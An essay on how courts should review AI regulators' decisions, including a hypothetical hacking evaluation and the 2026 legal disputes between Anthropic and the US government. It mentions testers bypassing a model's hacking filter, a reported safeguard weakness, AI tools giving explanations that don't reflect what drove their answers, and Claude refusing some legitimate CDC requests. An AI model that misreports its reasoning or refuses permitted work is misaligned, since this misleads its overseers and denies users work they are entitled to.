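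The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the ECB's refusal to exclude the other 34%. It reasoned that the French state guaranteed the savings and that people saw them as a safe place for money in a crisis. But the ECB had already considered these features and concluded that they didn't eliminate the risk. The Court of Justice found that the General Court had weighed the same facts differently without showing that the ECB had made a manifest error, and it upheld the refusal.

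In the hypothetical case, an EU judge could therefore annul a delay if the regulator ignored evidence that somebody had left a password in the simulated network, but not merely because the judge would worry less than the regulator about undefended networks.

Fines get closer scrutiny. The AI Act gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over the Commission's fines on model providers, so EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine without finding a manifest error. A developer that appeals therefore risks a larger fine. In competition cases, this power covers the size of the fine, while the finding that a company broke the law gets ordinary review. Closer review of fines is sensible because setting a fair penalty takes less technical knowledge than predicting an attack and is rarely urgent.

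British judges traditionally ask whether a decision is so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it, and they also look for flaws in the reasoning. In 2018 the High Court struck down a cut in defence lawyers' fees partly because the government had relied on a bad statistical analysis. The court listed a "serious logical or methodological error" among the flaws that make a decision irrational. Treating three successes in ten attempts as a precise rate of 30% could be such an error.

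### Two decisions about the same test

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model makes two objections. It says that a password left in the network explains the three successes, and it reports that the model failed in all 20 of its own attempts on a defended network. It also offers to release the model with a filter that refuses hacking requests. The regulator could write this:

> The model took over a company network in 30% of attempts and therefore poses a grave danger. The developer's objections do not change our view. Because of the substantial uncertainty about advanced AI, no milder measure would be adequate. We delay the release for 30 days.

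This decision would probably fail in any of the three legal systems, even if the model were dangerous. The regulator states a precise rate based on ten attempts and doesn't mention that the network was a simulation. It dismisses the developer's evidence without discussing it and rejects the filter in one phrase, much as NHTSA passed over airbags. *Tetra Laval* makes ignoring a company's own offer risky in Europe too. The regulator also gives no reason for choosing 30 days when three days of testing would resolve much of the uncertainty. In the United States, its lawyers couldn't correct any of these defects in court.

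A better version takes about a page:

> The model took over our test network in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish its true success rate, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The developer says that an exposed password explains the successes, but the logs show that the model used the password only once. If we count that attempt as a failure, two successes remain, and the interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Even at 3%, an attacker who made 30 independent attempts would probably succeed at least once. In the developer's own test, the model failed 20 times out of 20 on a defended network. We accept this result, though it is compatible with a success rate as high as 17%. We can also infer little from it about networks without defenders, and most of the hospitals in a survey in our file have nobody watching their networks at night. We considered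 allowing the release with the developer's filter, but our testers got past it in two hours. We delay the release for seven days. In the first three, we will remove the password and run 90 more attempts. We will send the developer the results the same day and then reconsider this order.

A judge might disagree with this decision and still uphold it. The regulator has used the test for a limited purpose and has been open about the uncertainty, as the nuclear commission was in *Baltimore Gas*. It has also explained why it is acting before it collects more evidence, as *State Farm* generally requires. Its reason is that a model released today can do harm while evaluators are still testing it.

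The developer could still dispute particular facts. If the logs showed that the model had used the password in all three successful attempts, the regulator would have no valid successes. Ten failures in ten attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, but the regulator could say the same of almost any model after ten attempts, so it would have no particular reason to stop this one.

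Judges also need a third option besides upholding or cancelling a badly explained order. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that after *Seven County*, a court that returns a flawed environmental analysis to an agency doesn't always have to suspend the project in the meantime. In a case about a dangerous model, a judge could similarly leave a seven-day order in force and give the regulator 48 hours to answer the point about the password. Judges should use this option sparingly, because a regulator that always got a second chance would have little reason to explain its decision properly the first time.

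### How much should judges defer?

The simplest argument for deference is that judges may replace a mediocre technical judgment with a worse one. If each side brings experts to court, the developer can probably afford more impressive ones. Close review is also slow. Crédit lyonnais's parent company first applied to the ECB in 2015, and the Court of Justice issued the final ruling eight years later. A bank can wait that long for a ruling on its accounts, but a ruling on an AI model could come too late because the model may be obsolete in a year.

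Close review also pushes a regulator towards leniency. Even if judges never made a mistake, evaluators would learn that blocking a model leads to months of litigation while approving it leads to none, because the people at risk can rarely sue.

The argument against deference is that officials can hide bad reasons behind technical uncertainty. NHTSA's decision to drop its rule is a fair example. The Secretary of Transportation had reopened the matter because of the car industry's economic difficulties, and the agency then justified the result mainly with a prediction about belt use. The prediction may have been sincere, but a judge needed no engineering expertise to notice that the agency had written nothing about requiring only airbags.

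This weakens the argument from expertise. A judge may be unable to say whether three successes in ten justify a week's delay, but can easily see that the regulator never answered the point about the password. Judges should therefore be strict about whether the facts are right and whether the reasons respond to the evidence, and lenient about the final choice between defensible levels of caution. They should also become stricter as an order gets longer, because the regulator may have only ten attempts to look at on the first day but should have the other 90 by the time it asks for 30 days.

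Judicial review of an agency's reasons works better against careless officials than dishonest ones, because a lawyer can write a good explanation for a decision made to please a minister. American courts usually don't see an agency's internal drafts. A statute could require the regulator to include the evaluators' original, unedited test report in the record, so that a judge could see whether the final version left out their doubts.

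### Auditing the regulator's own AI

The regulator may also rely on AI. A hundred hacking attempts of four hours each would produce far more logs than a small team could read closely, so the evaluators might use an AI tool to determine which attempts succeeded. The judge would then review a decision based partly on the output of a second AI system. American federal agencies have already reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, according to Caputo.

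He proposes that judges check whether the agency audited such a tool, rather than trust it because experts chose it or try to work out for themselves how it functions. He calls this approach "deference to audit". The agency would keep a dossier on the tool's purpose, training data, error rates, known weaknesses and changes over time. If the dossier met published standards and someone independent had verified the audit, a court would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. The developer could still win by proving a specific flaw. An update that substantially changed the tool's results would require notice and a new explanation.

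The idea has promise because judges are good at checking whether somebody followed a procedure, and one audit can support many decisions. But a good audit result can still be misleading when successes are rare. Suppose the tool detects every success but also counts 5% of failures as successes. If a model succeeds in two of 100 attempts, the tool will report about seven successes. For rare events, a judge should ask for the false alarm rate and require a person to check every success the tool reports, which here means reading about seven logs instead of 100.

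Independence is harder to achieve. Caputo suggests several auditors, including units inside agencies, the Government Accountability Office and inspectors general, but most would need more technical staff. He also warns that agencies may come to depend on the companies that sell them AI. This is a particular problem for an AI regulator, because the best tool for scoring a developer's model may come from that developer or its closest rival. The regulator should at least compare tools from two suppliers and have people resolve any disagreements between the results.

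The proposal also covers only the agency's tools, not the models it regulates. A perfect audit of the scoring tool would establish that the model succeeded three times, but not whether three successes on an undefended network justify a delay. AI may make that judgment harder to review. Caputo points out that AI systems can produce plausible explanations that don't reflect what drove their answers. If the regulator also uses AI to write its decisions, judges will have to check the written reasons against the logs, however persuasive those reasons are.

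Caputo writes that he would be proved wrong if the cost of audits rose as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then be just another layer of paperwork.

### Who should hear the case?

Some legal systems send technical disputes to specialists. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal hears cases in panels of three, which often include an economist or accountant alongside the lawyers. A similar panel that included a security engineer could easily follow an argument about password security.

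In 1910 Congress created a specialist court, the Commerce Court, to review the orders of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the national railroad regulator. It soon had a reputation for favouring the railroads. The Senate removed one of its judges over improper business dealings with companies including railroads, and Congress abolished the court in 1913. A court for frontier AI would deal repeatedly with the same five to ten companies and might go months without a case. A better option would be to add technical members to an existing court or tribunal, where they would spend most of their time on other software and security disputes.

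Judges can also appoint their own experts. American federal judges rarely do, and when they review an agency's decision they normally look only at the agency's record. An expert could still explain that record without adding new evidence, for example by telling the judge within a day what the logs show about the password. Finding an expert who has never worked for the developer or a competitor would take longer than a day, so courts should keep a list of vetted experts.

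Some evidence will have to stay secret, such as test questions about viruses or a rival developer's results. The judge should see all of it in a closed hearing, and so should the outside lawyers and engineers who have already seen the regulator's file. For evidence too sensitive to show even them, Britain uses special advocates. These are security-cleared lawyers who argue for a party in closed hearings but generally can't discuss the case with that party once they have seen the secret material.

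A special advocate who can't consult the developer's engineers may miss the best answer to a technical point. The regulator should therefore always have to give the developer a summary detailed enough to reply to. It can withhold the questions about viruses, but the developer needs to know what ability the evaluators tested, what they counted as a success and how many attempts succeeded.

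## What happened when the United States restricted an AI developer without an AI statute?

Anthropic received no such summary before the Department of War (the Department of Defense's current name for itself) barred it from military supply chains in March 2026. The company learned the factual basis for the decision only after it had sued. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, in a letter the government didn't publish. Officials relied on procurement law in the first case and probably on export-control law in the second, neither of which Congress wrote to make AI safe.

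### A dispute over military use

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of the first case. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the department use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses".

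Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

The department objected to a private company limiting what the military could lawfully do. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand didn't single out Anthropic. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, Anthropic's leaders said that officials who needed an exception would have to call the company in real time. A military planner would understandably find that unacceptable.

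On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government could not do without it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

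The government's whole justification is in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, after both posts. He described Claude as a black box under the control of a hostile company, which could disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations, argued with the department in the press and questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day.

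### The California judgment of 27 August

Anthropic sued in California over the two posts and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a statute about sensitive military computer systems. Judge Lin suspended the measures in March and in August ruled for the company on most of its claims.

Lin's first ground was free speech. The timing of the posts, and their attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, convinced her that the company's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken them without that criticism. It argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin didn't accept this, because Anthropic's usage restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance and nobody had mentioned a supply chain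 risk until the dispute became public.

Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it is managing its own staff and contractors. Lin held that this more lenient test didn't apply, because telling private companies whom they may trade with is an act of government, and that the measures would fail it anyway. Her finding concerns the punishment, and she accepted that the department could have stopped buying Claude.

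On due process, Lin held that Anthropic had lost both its good name and its right to be considered for federal work. She relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had decided nine days earlier. The department had labelled Hesai, a technology company, a "Chinese military company". The appeals court held that the government must first notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing, unless there is a specific need for urgency. Lin saw no principled reason to treat the Anthropic designation differently.

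She then weighed the interests as *Mathews* requires, and the risk of a mistake mattered most. Michael's main technical claim was wrong, because once Claude is on the department's systems, Anthropic can't see how the department uses it, change it or switch it off. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone uses it. The government stopped defending the claim during the lawsuit. Writing to Anthropic and waiting a few days would probably have exposed the error, which is a good practical argument for hearing a developer before acting on a theory about its technology.

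The third ground was statutory authority. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The designation itself failed because § 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a power against covert attacks, and openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary.

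Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law required. Under § 3252 he had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He wrote to the congressional committees that none was available, but he did not discuss any alternatives, including the obvious one of ending the contract with Anthropic's help. The department's regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but the regulation still named the under secretary for intelligence.

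Lin also found the decision arbitrary under the *State Farm* test, partly because the government's reasons kept changing. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates. The most awkward evidence for the government was an email he had sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government could not easily reply that a signed contract would have removed the danger, because its own lawyers had argued that Anthropic could secretly tamper with Claude whatever the contract said. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

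Finally, she held that when nine agencies, including the Department of War, cut off Claude on the president's or Hegseth's orders, they violated a section of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) that forbids sanctions without legal authority.

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. It had cited procurement statutes only in passing, and a president who exceeds a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution. The claim about sanctions failed against five other agencies because the record didn't show that they had made a final decision. Lin also dismissed every claim against four bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board, that had taken no action against Anthropic.

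She found that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and to a permanent injunction. The department remained free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues the government's case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He agrees that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a fair point about the contract, but it does less to explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company with a military contract couldn't use Claude for unrelated work.

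### The same quarrel under a second statute

On the same day in March, Hegseth also designated Anthropic under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal procurement. Anthropic had to challenge that designation separately in the D.C. Circuit.

In April, three judges refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict".

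The same judges upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. The result depended largely on the wording of the second statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can manipulate a product without bad intentions. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, he counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation.

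Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage and that the majority had left contractors to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and being designated a national security threat. Her reading seems more natural, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage. Every developer shapes what its model will and won't do, so on the majority's reading almost any safeguard that hinders an agency could count as manipulation. Katsas's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in one statute and "an adversary" in the other, and presumably intended the two to differ in meaning.

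The majority also deferred to the government far more than Lin did. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from some of the same events. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority treated the refusals as evidence that Claude might fail when the military needed it. Lin also pointed out that Amodei had told the department he did not object to the operation that Michael mentioned. The majority thought the disagreement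 had left officials reasonably unsure what Claude would do, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped the claim about remote control in this case too, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates.

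The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It also held that prompt notice after the decision and a chance to contest it satisfied due process.

The due process finding is more troubling for future cases. Section 4713 normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond before an agency excludes it. An agency may postpone these steps for an "urgent national security interest", which Hegseth declared. Yet the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it could have heard Anthropic during the first 30, even if it needed the full period to replace a system its forces relied on.

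On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. For now, the exclusion from military supply chains stands, while Lin's judgment blocks the wider measures.

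### What a procurement case can show

The government was acting mainly as a customer, and a customer can reject a product for almost any reason. A regulator needs a much stronger reason to stop everyone else from buying it. The department also complained that Claude refused too much, which is nearly the opposite of a safety regulator's concern. Neither court had to decide whether the model could cause a catastrophe, or how much evidence of that would justify restricting it.

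The case still has lessons for anyone drafting an AI law, because the choice between "an adversary" and "any person" helped to decide whether a designation survived. If a statute lets a regulator act against a model's "unsafe design", for instance, its drafters should specify whether that includes a safeguard that a government customer dislikes.

The September ruling could also make a safety regulator's job harder. The regulator would want developers to train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the ruling lets a defence official treat some refusals as a security risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials argue that the ruling will discourage developers from adopting safeguards. This may be overstated, because most safeguards never conflict with military work,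 but a developer that hopes for defence contracts will hesitate to adopt the ones that might.

### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the department told it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it took both models offline for everyone. They stayed offline until Commerce withdrew the letter on 30 June.

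Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the letter most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce's regulations under that Act list goods, software and technology that need an export licence. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which would explain why the letter covered Anthropic's staff.

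Commerce can impose licence requirements beyond those on its published list by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The requirement covers a particular export that Commerce sees as at risk of dangerous use, and it applies immediately. In August 2022, Commerce used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it published general rules that October.

Commerce doesn't need to consult anyone outside the government first, because the Act exempts functions under it from most of the APA (sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5 of the US Code). Sections 553 to 559 include notice and comment and the rules for formal hearings. Sections 701 to 706 contain the ordinary right to judicial review, including the test of arbitrary reasoning that Anthropic used in California. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, and perhaps argue that Commerce plainly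 exceeded the statute. The Act does require a hearing on the record before Commerce imposes a civil penalty, so a developer that ignored the June letter would have had more procedural protection against the fine than against the order that took its products off the market.

The letter didn't need interagency review either. Under a 1995 executive order, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review applications for export licences, but that process starts only when a company applies. An "is informed" letter comes earlier, because it creates the need to apply. The White House's review of significant regulations doesn't cover such a letter, since a letter to one company isn't a general rule.

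It is doubtful that the law reached this far. Model weights best fit the idea of exported technology, but customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights. Rozenshtein notes that export controls haven't traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American software as an online service. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. Commerce could argue instead that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block them.

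Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points to a power to send such letters about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, a category that doesn't obviously include cyberattacks. The article calls the order's breadth unprecedented, although Commerce has used similar letters fairly regularly for chips.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a serious weakness in Fable's safeguards. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the letter was a reluctant last resort after the company refused. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

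Anthropic said that the weakness was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government had known about before Fable's release. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same problem. If so, taking two models offline would have done little to stop attackers, who could have used a competitor's model. Commerce published neither its letter nor its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth. The withdrawal doesn't settle the matter, since it would make sense whether the government had initially overreacted or the weakness had been fixed.

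In one way, this episode is more relevant to safety regulation than the first, because the government issued the order in response to what a model might help people do. But the government never had to defend a public record, and the letter led to no ruling on whether Commerce can use export law this way again.

### Both episodes against the same tests

| Test | Supply chain designations | June export letter |
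|---|---|---|
| Public standard | Two published definitions, which two courts applied with opposite results | Published export regulations, but no public statement of which one applied |
| Notice | A deadline for accepting contract terms, but no warning of the factual case | On Sacks's account, a request to fix or withdraw the model |
| Evidence | A four-page memorandum and later declarations | Not public |
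| Reasons | Public during the lawsuits, and partly abandoned | Known only through public statements by each side |
| Hearing | None beforehand; 30 days to ask for reconsideration | None required |
| Review | Two courts, taking about six and seven months | No ordinary APA review; withdrawn after 18 days |
| Equal treatment | The same contract clause for every supplier, but a designation only for Anthropic | Only Anthropic, which said that rivals' models had the same weakness |

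The designations do better on evidence, reasons and review, mainly because Anthropic could force the government to explain itself in court. Without the lawsuits, nobody outside the government would have known that the main technical claim was mistaken.

The June letter may do better on notice. If Sacks is right, Anthropic knew what worried officials and had a chance to respond, though no statute required them to give it one. The letter does badly on most of the other tests. Other developers couldn't tell from it what to fix, and it fell well short of Fuller's requirement that rules be public.

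Both episodes raise doubts about equal treatment. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth also celebrated the June letter as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. His remark makes an innocent explanation harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that Commerce shared his motives. Commerce could have strengthened its position by publishing the criteria it had applied.

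### Regulation by agreement

The government also tries to influence developers by asking them to cooperate. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a testing body in the Commerce Department examine their major new models before and after release. The body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can report what it finds but can't delay a release. Such agreements need no statute, and officials can change the tests as quickly as the models change. Anthropic likewise briefed senior officials at several agencies about its Mythos model before offering it to anyone outside the company.

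On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), but it has no legal force.

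Agreements work best for sharing information. A developer gets a free second opinion on whether its model can help with a biological weapon, and the government learns about the model early. They work badly when following the government's advice would lose the developer money. A company that dismissed its auditor the week before a profitable launch would break its promise, but the agreement isn't legally binding. The Federal Trade Commission might act against the company if it had misled customers about its promises, but by then customers would already have the model.

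It is also unclear how voluntary an agreement with the government is when the government can do what it did in March and June. A developer that fears a designation or a letter might treat an informal request to delay a model as an order. If Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that the administration already prevents releases regularly, the United States has a form of licensing without written standards or a right of appeal.

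The threat could also damage testing, because the department that runs the tests also sent the June letter. A developer that finds a weakness has less reason to report it if the department may respond with an order to shut down. A legislature could protect developers from fines if they report problems early, while still allowing a short restriction if the danger is urgent.

### Did the government have a better choice?

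The events of June provide the strongest argument for improvising. No federal statute specifically empowered anyone to pause a model. A new rule would have taken more than a year, and a new Act of Congress perhaps longer. If Sacks's account is right, officials learned that foreign hackers could use a public model to attack hospitals, and its developer refused to act. Officials would then have had a good defence for using the nearest available law, especially as they lifted the restriction after 18 days. Just Security acknowledges that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except private, one-off directives.

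The March designations are much harder to defend as an emergency measure. The restrictions that supposedly created the danger were two years old, Anthropic had offered to help with a handover, and the department planned to go on using Claude for up to six months.

Even in June, export law suited the problem poorly because it sorts people by nationality, which has little to do with who might misuse a model. Read literally, the letter let an American criminal keep using Fable but barred a French engineer at Anthropic who might have been repairing the safeguards. The order became a general shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality. A law about dangerous models could have let officials order a narrower fix, such as blocking hacking requests from everyone, and apply it to any rival model with the same weakness.

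A few days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a federal power to block dangerous models. He wanted this power to depend on independent assessments, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein also concludes that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

A statute wouldn't guarantee that officials consider milder measures or let a developer respond before they act. Section 3252 required Hegseth to consider milder measures, and he signed the designation without showing that he had. Section 4713 gave suppliers 30 days to respond, but its exception for urgent cases let him act first. But § 3252 did set requirements that a court could enforce, and Judge Lin used them to strike down the designation. An AI law with a loosely worded emergency clause, or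 with an exemption from judicial review like the one in export law, would lose much of that benefit.
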